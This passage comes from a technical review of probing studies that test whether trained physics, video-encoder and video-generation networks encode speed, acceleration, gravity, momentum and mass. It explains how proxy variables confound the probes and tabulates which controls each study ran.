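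The frozen probe's success is also ambiguous. Apart from a factor that depends on the masses, the force vector is a function of position, so the probe may succeed because the network encodes direction and distance in a convenient form. The baseline of 0.45 rules out only a linear readout of the raw positions. A more appropriate baseline would be a flexible readout of position that could calculate 1/r² itself.

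Symbolic regression on the probe's output gave mixed results. The best formula contained 0.1/r² plus a sine term. A simpler candidate, 1/(1/r + 1.16), makes the force increase with distance. In our solar system, the probe did well on most planets, but for Venus the correlation between its output and the true force was only about 0.4.

The two studies may also have fitted the frozen probe and fine-tuned the network on different data. The probe appears to have been fitted on 10,000 examples from the varied pretraining distribution, while the fine-tuning data had only one star mass. Fitting a frozen probe on the single-mass data and fine-tuning on the varied data would separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

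Both readings can be partly right because they rest on different tests. Vafa and colleagues test whether the network generalises from a few examples in line with Newtonian mechanics, whereas Internò and colleagues test whether force is decodable before any fine-tuning. Force can be decodable from a network that does not generalise in this way. Vafa and colleagues also note that a standard probe cannot show which of several decodable quantities a network uses.

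A third explanation is that the network never learned an accurate map of space. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own list of numbers, which did not initially indicate which intervals were neighbours. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to predict the coordinates from these lists after training and got an R² of only about 0.86. They argue that a network that cannot locate a planet precisely cannot calculate its distance or the force on it. However, they probed only these input lists, and later layers may have had a more accurate map.

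Liu and colleagues trained their own networks on continuous coordinates. Networks given a long history fitted an ellipse to the whole orbit, as Kepler did, while those given only the most recent positions developed representations of force. However, the product of the gravitational constant and the star's mass was 1 in every orbit, so the force per unit mass was always 1/r². Force and distance therefore determined each other, and probes on these data cannot separate them.

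### Results and controls

The table covers the main decoding results above and Vafa's fine-tuning result. "Untested" means that the study reports no such test for that result.

| Result | Chance baseline | Untrained network | Proxies alone | Unseen physical parameters | Changing the activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix exponential in oscillators, R² 0.84 (Kantamneni and colleagues) | Untested | Untested | Survived against two rival quantities | Untested for the probe | Survived in 18 of 25 networks |
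| Pendulum energy, R² 1.00 (Liao and Cao) | Untested for R² | Untested | Untested; turning angle would score 1 | Untested | No effect on next state by τ |
| Wave energy, R² 0.13 in the next-state network (Liao and Cao) | Untested for R² | Untested | Untested | Untested | No effect on next state by τ |
| Kinetic energy of a fluid, R² 0.92 (Liao and Cao) | Untested for R² | Untested | Untested | Untested | Almost no effect on next state by τ |
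| Total energy of coupled springs, single activations (Song and colleagues) | Unclear how random values were drawn | Untested | Displacement and velocity compared; frequency and phase untested | Untested | Untested; gradients only |
| Orbital force, frozen probe, correlation 0.91 (Internò and colleagues) | Untested | Untested | Survived against a linear readout of the input; flexible readout untested | Survived on 50 test sets | Untested |
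| Orbital force after fine-tuning (Vafa and colleagues) | Untested | Untested | Untested | Failed; a different formula for each of five samples | Untested |

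## Decoding results in video models

A network that processes video starts from pixels, so it must locate objects before it can encode their speed or energy. Researchers have probed video encoders, which turn a clip into activations for other programs to use, and video generators, which produce new footage. Most of the probing clips come from simulators, and readers can use the published parameter ranges to calculate how well a proxy would have scored.

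### Acceleration in clips that start from rest

Joseph and colleagues probed two families of encoders trained on partly hidden videos. V-JEPA 2 learns to predict the activations of the hidden regions, and VideoMAE-v2 learns to predict their pixels. The researchers simulated two datasets of a ball moving in a straight line across a frictionless floor, seen from above. In the first, the ball moves at constant speed, and the 392 clips combine 8 directions, 7 speeds from 1 to 7 metres per second and 7 starting positions. In the second, a constant force accelerates the ball from rest, and the 280 clips combine 8 directions, 5 accelerations from 2 to 10 metres per second squared and 7 starting positions. Every clip has 16 frames and lasts 0.67 seconds.

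They averaged the activations over each clip and fitted linear probes at every layer, using a grouped split. The probes could decode speed and the magnitude of acceleration from the earliest layers, but could decode direction reliably only from about a third of the way through the network. Because acceleration became decodable at the same stage as velocity, they concluded that the networks do not need to represent velocity first and derive acceleration from it.

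The clips cannot support that conclusion because every accelerating ball starts from rest and moves for the same time T. Its final speed is therefore aT and it travels a distance of ½aT², where a is the acceleration.

| Acceleration (m/s²) | Final speed (m/s) | Average speed (m/s) | Distance travelled (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
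| 8 | 5.33 | 2.67 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 2.22 |

Acceleration is therefore a fixed multiple of final speed, average speed and distance, and its correlation with each is 1. This inference from the published parameters assumes that the acceleration probe was fitted only on the accelerating clips. A probe that decodes average speed would score as well as one that decodes acceleration, and it would succeed at the same layers as a speed probe. The researchers took that pattern as evidence against a velocity stage.

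The conclusion could still be true, and two tests of it need no new simulations. One applies the acceleration probe to the constant-speed clips, where the correct answer is always zero but a probe that reads distance would predict three times the ball's speed, or 3 to 21 metres per second squared. The other plays the accelerating clips backwards. A ball that sped up towards the right now moves left and slows down, so its velocity has reversed but its acceleration still points right. A probe for the rightward component of acceleration should give the same answer in both versions, while a readout of displacement would change sign. *Frozen in a Frame* uses a related pair to test for velocity, rendering two states with identical positions and opposite velocities.

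A fuller test needs clips with varied starting speeds. Three balls can each cover 2 metres in 0.67 seconds if one speeds up from 1 to 5 metres per second, one stays at 3, and one slows from 5 to 1. Their average speeds are equal, but their accelerations are 6, 0 and −6 metres per second squared. Their final speeds still rise with acceleration, so a second set of clips has to keep final speed fixed and vary the average. No single set can remove acceleration's correlations with both average and final speed, because in clips of equal duration acceleration is proportional to the difference between the two speeds.

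Even a probe that passed on both sets would not show whether the model needs a velocity stage to compute acceleration. If a layer stores the speeds at the start and end of the clip separately, a linear probe can obtain acceleration by subtracting one from the other. Showing that no velocity stage is needed would require a layer where acceleration is decodable but those speeds are not. Such a layer may be hard to find, since speed is decodable from the earliest layers.

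The speed result has a milder version of the same problem. In the constant-speed clips, distance is always 0.67 times speed, so a probe could predict speed from how much of the floor the ball crosses, without using the timing of the frames. Fast balls may also leave the floor, which would be a second cue to speed. If the 8-metre-square floor is centred on the area where the balls start, more than half of the balls moving parallel to a side at 7 metres per second would cross its edge before the clip ends, but none would at 3 metres per second or less. Clips of different lengths would separate speed from distance, and a larger floor would remove the second cue.

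### Direction

Direction is better separated. Each of the 8 directions occurs with every speed, so neither predicts the other. The ball's displacement predicts direction only imperfectly, because it also grows with speed. For these seven speeds, the best linear prediction of direction (expressed as a sine and cosine) from displacement has an R² of 0.80. The probe on V-JEPA 2 reached 0.97, so it must have used something closer to direction itself.

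Joseph and colleagues also fitted direction probes on one half of the frame and tested them on the other. The probes transferred poorly in early layers and much better from about a third of the way through the network, where direction also became decodable from small individual regions. A probe that relied on location-specific activations would have failed this test. The ball, floor and range of speeds were the same in both halves, so the test does not cover changes in appearance.

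They did not compare the encoders with an untrained network or with a network that processes frames separately. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) made the second comparison on different clips. Probes for motion direction scored 98.8 on V-JEPA and 97.4 on SigLIP, a network trained on single images and captions. Probes for speed scored 81.2 and 73.5. A high score for direction is therefore weak evidence that a network learned about motion from training on video, at least on clips like those.

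On CLEVRER, a dataset of simulated scenes with several colliding objects, probes for the velocity of individual objects showed a similar rise about a third of the way through the encoders, but the average R² was only around 0.2 or less. The 0.97 measured for one ball on an empty floor therefore did not carry over to these scenes. The low scores do not show that the encoders lose information about motion, because averaging activations over a whole clip mixes several objects, and collisions change their velocities.

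Two interventions tested how the encoder represents direction. The first stopped attention, the mechanism that passes information between regions of the video, from using nearby regions and frames in the layers where direction emerges. The R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14, while accuracy at classifying still images hardly changed. The second overwrote the activations along the directions that 20 successive probes had found, to make every ball appear to move at 90 degrees. A separate probe, fitted on other videos, then gave angles that were on average 11.9 degrees from the target, compared with 82.9 degrees before. Because a probe measured the result, this shows that other probes can read direction from the overwritten activations, but not that the network uses direction to make its own predictions.

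### Video generators and their inputs

In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) probed three diffusion models that generate a video from its first frame: Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. They simulated 200 videos of each of three scenarios: a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding elastically, and a ball flying along a parabola. They compressed each video into the form the model works with, added noise, and recorded the activations during a single denoising pass.

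The probes were ridge regressions, trained and tested on different videos. For most results, the researchers averaged the activations over a disc around the object. The disc covered 1–2% of the positions in the network's grid. A permutation control across videos gave an average R² of −0.056. The input baseline was the same kind of probe applied to the noisy compressed video and the clean first frame, averaged over the same disc. The table gives scores at a middle noise level, with the baseline in brackets.

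| Quantity | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, rolling | 0.98 (0.84) | 0.98 (0.85) | 0.91 (0.78) |
| Direction, one component, rolling | 0.99 (0.92) | 0.99 (0.74) | 0.87 (0.88) |
| Gravity, flight | 0.92 (0.27) | 0.90 (0.21) | 0.61 (0.30) |
| Mass, rolling | 0.96 (0.28) | 0.90 (0.36) | 0.94 (0.57) |
| Momentum, rolling | 0.93 (0.48) | 0.90 (0.50) | 0.85 (0.52) |
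| Kinetic energy, rolling | 0.89 (0.55) | 0.87 (0.55) | 0.78 (0.53) |

As the researchers reduced the noise, the baseline caught up with the activations for speed and direction, but not for gravity. Even with the least noise, the activations outperformed the gravity baseline by at least 0.40 in every network, so gravity is much easier to read from the network's activations than from its input. This doesn't show that the input lacks the information, because the network computes its activations from that input. Ghorbani raises the same objection to comparisons with a model's own estimate.

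The gap between the activations and the baseline also depends on which part of the frame the baseline covers. For mass in Wan 2.1, the baseline scored 0.28 on the disc but 0.93 on the whole frame, where the activations scored only 0.03 higher. The disc grows and shrinks with the ball, so averaging over it hides the ball's size, which is the cue for mass in these videos. Most of the apparent gain for mass therefore comes from a weak baseline. For gravity, the whole-frame baseline was close to 0 in all three networks, so the choice of region does not explain the gain.

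The disc could also have leaked information about the motion, because the researchers placed it using the ball's true position. They tested this with two decoy discs of the same size, placed away from the ball. One mirrored the ball's motion and the other stayed still. The moving decoy retained some information about directional quantities, so the disc's path does reveal something about the motion. The still decoy scored much lower, and both scored below the disc on the ball.

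### Speed before and after a collision

The collision videos provide the best control on speed. A ball's speeds before and after contact correlate at only 0.22, so a readout of one would explain about 5% of the variance in the other. Kneifl and colleagues fitted probes for each speed on activations from both parts of the video.

Probes scored highest on activations from the same part of the video, before or after contact, as the speed they predicted. Probes for the speed after contact retained 80% of that score in Wan 2.1, 57% in CogVideoX-1.5 and 51% in Open-Sora 2.0 when they used activations from before contact. Probes for the speed before contact retained 67%, 51% and 10%, respectively, when they used activations from after contact. The correlation between the two speeds is far too weak to explain most of these results. Each position can receive information from the whole video, including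 the frames after the collision, so the networks were not predicting the future.

These videos also separate speed from distance. Contact occurs between 25% and 65% of the way through each video, at a time drawn independently of the speeds. If we ignore the few setups the researchers discarded, the distance a ball covers before contact would predict its speed with a linear R² of only about 0.54. The probes for current speed in Wan 2.1 and CogVideoX-1.5 scored 0.95.

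### Gravity and vertical speed

Joseph's rolling balls could not be used to isolate acceleration. In the flight videos, the acceleration is gravity, which varies between 0.14 and 0.26 metres per second squared. It varies independently of the upward launch speed, which ranges from 0.24 to 0.43 metres per second. Gravity cannot be inferred from a single frame or from the launch speed alone.

The vertical speed at the end of the flight is a stronger proxy for gravity. It equals the launch speed minus gravity times the length of the video, 3.375 seconds. Variation in gravity changes this final speed by up to 0.41 metres per second, while variation in launch speed changes it by up to 0.19, so the final speed predicts gravity with an R² of about 0.82. The net change in height is a weaker proxy, with an R² of about 0.53.

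Wan 2.1's score of 0.92 and CogVideoX-1.5's score of 0.90 are higher than both proxies' scores, which suggests that the models' activations contain more than either proxy. But they are only modestly higher than the score for final speed, which could easily reach Open-Sora's 0.61. Kneifl and colleagues report no proxy baseline. Widening the range of launch speeds to about 0.4 metres per second would lower the proxy's R² to roughly 0.5, and a much wider range would lower it further.

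The same calculation applies to their finding that gravity can be decoded from a single time step inside the network, with an R² between 0.41 and 0.81. The compressed video at that step scored only 0.07–0.12, so the network must have made information from other frames easier to decode there. But near the end of the flight, a probe that reads the current vertical speed rather than gravity could also score between 0.41 and 0.81.

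### Mass, momentum and energy

In all three scenarios, every ball has the same density. The researchers chose this so that mass, momentum and kinetic energy could be inferred from the videos, but it also means that a probe for mass cannot be distinguished from a probe for size.

Another problem is that a network that stored size and speed separately, without multiplying them, would get almost the same scores for momentum and kinetic energy. In the rolling videos, radius varies twofold and speed fourfold, independently of each other. With these ranges, mass alone predicts the magnitude of the momentum with an R² of 0.65, and the best weighted sum of mass and speed reaches 0.92. For kinetic energy, the corresponding figures are 0.36 and 0.85. The three networks scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.85 for momentum, and 0.89, 0.87 and 0.78 for kinetic energy.

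In the collision videos, the magnitude of total momentum correlates with total kinetic energy at 0.85. Total mass correlates with the magnitude of momentum at 0.71 and with kinetic energy at 0.73. Kneifl and colleagues list these correlations as a limitation because they make it hard to tell which quantity a network encodes. The whole-frame input baseline for total kinetic energy was already between 0.74 and 0.80, probably because large balls have more energy and are easy to recognise.

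A proxy baseline that predicts momentum and energy from mass and speed, with and without their product, would show whether the activations add anything. Varying density at fixed size would separate mass from size, but only in the collision videos, where the rebound reveals the ratio of the masses.

### Transfer after adjusting gain and offset

Kneifl and colleagues checked whether the probes depended on a scene's appearance by fitting them on one scene and testing them on another. They replaced a wooden floor with a checkerboard, a ball with a can, the view from above with a side view, or two colliding balls with five.

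With no adjustment, 26 of the 57 R² scores were negative and the median was 0.16. The predictions still had a median correlation of 0.896 with the true values, so most of the error came from a change in scale. Refitting only the gain and offset on ten videos from the new scene raised the median R² to 0.876 for Wan 2.1 and 0.905 for CogVideoX-1.5, but only to 0.295 for Open-Sora 2.0. In the original scenes, the medians were 0.981, 0.977 and 0.842, respectively.

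All the correlations in the new scenes were positive, so none of these recoveries required reversing a prediction. Probes on the whole frame transferred far worse than probes on the disc, except when a can replaced the ball. The table shows the adjusted R² for the disc probes, with Wan 2.1 first and CogVideoX-1.5 second.

| Quantity | New floor | Can instead of ball | Side view | Five balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
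| Direction, one component | 0.97, 0.94 | 0.93, 0.93 | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.98, 0.96 |
| Speed | 0.88, 0.89 | 0.94, 0.93 | 0.54, 0.47 | 0.93, 0.92 |
| Momentum | 0.63, 0.48 | 0.83, 0.57 | 0.46, 0.40 | 0.80, 0.82 |
| Radius | 0.80, 0.82 | Not applicable | 0.53, 0.44 | 0.93, 0.96 |

Momentum and radius had some of the worst results overall. This fits the explanation that the momentum probe relies partly on apparent size, which a new background or camera angle can easily distort.

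The can scene is a weak test of momentum because the can has a fixed radius, so its mass is presumably fixed too, and momentum is then just a multiple of speed. Consistent with this, fresh probes fitted on the can videos had the same published scores for momentum as for speed, to two decimal places, in all three networks. A momentum probe that combined size with speed could therefore score well on this scene by using only the speed part.

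These changes affect appearance but barely alter the physical relationships. Ball mass still follows from radius in the new scenes, and rolling distance still follows from speed. Good transfer is therefore evidence that a probe doesn't read floor texture or camera angle, but it provides little evidence about whether the probe reads mass or size. Testing on scenes that reverse the correlation, for instance with small dense balls and large light ones, would help distinguish the two.

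Direction is also the only quantity for which the researchers found a working intervention. They took 52 random starting points that produced videos of a ball rolling left and pushed the activations towards the probe's pattern for rightward motion. The ball then rolled right in 45% of cases in Wan 2.1, 35% in CogVideoX-1.5 and 31% in Open-Sora 2.0. A text prompt asking for rightward motion worked in 30%, 1.7% and 4% of cases, respectively. Pushing the activations the other way never made the ball roll right, but it made many videos impossible to classify, so the intervention also damages the output.

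### Position, contact and initial velocity

Jain and Wu studied Wan 2.2, another version of the Wan generator, with 5,000 simulated videos of falling, bouncing, rolling and colliding objects. They split the data by video and compared the trained network with an untrained copy and with probes fitted on shuffled labels. A linear probe for position had an average R² of 0.71 on the trained network, 0.39 on the untrained copy and about 0 with shuffled labels. For contact with another object or surface, the AUROC was 0.80, 0.70 and 0.51, in the same order. With a small neural network as the probe, R² for position was 0.88 on the trained network and 0.77 on the untrained copy, which suggests that much of the position information was present without training.

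These controls miss a possible proxy for position, which is the identity of the room. Jain and Wu measured position in each scene's world coordinates, and the videos show eight indoor scenes with different supporting surfaces. If those surfaces lie at different coordinates, the room partly predicts position, even in the test videos, because they show the same rooms as the training videos. Removing the activations' position-related directions raised the network's denoising error by 0.602, compared with 0.023 for other directions with equal variance. This is strong evidence that the network uses information in those directions, but that information could include the identity of the room. Measuring position relative to the supporting surface would remove the problem.

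Velocity was barely decodable. The linear probes had an average R² of −15, which suggests poor fitting more than missing information. The more flexible probes averaged −0.01 and reached 0.28 at best. Speed scores in Wan 2.1 were high, but they came from a different task. Jain and Wu predicted velocity in three dimensions, in rooms filmed from many angles, while the rolling videos show one ball from a fixed camera.

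Their motion targets did not vary independently either. In three of the five tasks, an object falls from a height of 0.5 to 0.7 metres. Under ordinary gravity it lands within the first 0.4 seconds of a two-second video, and its speed at each moment before landing is the same in every fall. Acceleration is also correlated with contact, because a falling object accelerates steadily until it touches something. The best scores for acceleration, 0.35 with a linear probe and 0.49 with a flexible one, could therefore come partly from contact, which the network does encode.

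In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) decoded initial position and initial velocity from three smaller video generators, using the parabolic videos of Kang and colleagues. They ran each generator's denoising process in reverse to recover its activations for each video, then fitted linear probes and reported the score from the best layer. The probes decoded initial position with an R² of at least 0.99 in every network. For initial velocity, R² was 0.88 in the smallest version of Wan and at least 0.99 in the other two generators. Probes on V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE performed about as well.

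Neither initial position nor velocity is a demanding test. The first frame shows the initial position. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025), which modelled its data on the same source, describes a ball launched horizontally under a fixed gravity of 9.8 metres per second squared. If the videos follow that description, horizontal velocity is constant and proportional to the horizontal distance travelled. Esmati and colleagues attribute Wan's lower score to the fine timing needed for an instantaneous quantity, but a probe could infer the velocity from the start and end of the path.

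They report an input baseline only for a different target, whether a video is physically plausible. Linear probes on the compressed video performed at chance, while probes inside the smallest Wan model averaged 81% accuracy. They concluded that the signal emerges inside the network. Ghorbani later used the size of local changes between frames in the same compressed video to identify the implausible video in a pair with 78% accuracy. The linear baseline had therefore missed information in the input, and the same could be true of the baselines for gravity.

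### Quantities and controls

The table combines the results for the seven main quantities. None of the studies compared these results with those from an untrained network. Jain and Wu reported that control only for position and contact. The results for shuffled targets, input baselines and new scenes come from Kneifl and colleagues. The ranges for new scenes cover Wan 2.1 and CogVideoX-1.5 after adjusting for gain and offset.

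| Quantity | Shuffled targets | Linear baseline on the input | New scenes | Separation from proxies | Changing the activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Passed | Passed; gap closes as noise falls | 0.47–0.94 | Separated from distance in collisions, not in rolling clips | No working intervention |
| Direction | Passed | Passed in two of three generators | 0.45–0.98 | Independent of speed; transfers between halves of the frame | Passed; 31–45% of balls changed direction |
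| Acceleration, from rest | Untested | Untested | Untested | Not separated from speed or distance | Untested |
| Gravity | Passed | Passed | Untested | Independent of launch speed; final vertical speed would score 0.82 | No working intervention |
| Momentum | Passed | Passed | 0.40–0.83 | Not separated; a weighted sum of mass and speed would score 0.92 | No working intervention |
| Kinetic energy | Passed | Passed | Untested | Not separated; a weighted sum of mass and speed would score 0.85 | No working intervention |
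| Mass | Passed | Passed on the disc; small gap on the whole frame in Wan 2.1 | Untested; radius 0.44–0.96 | Not separated from size | No working intervention |
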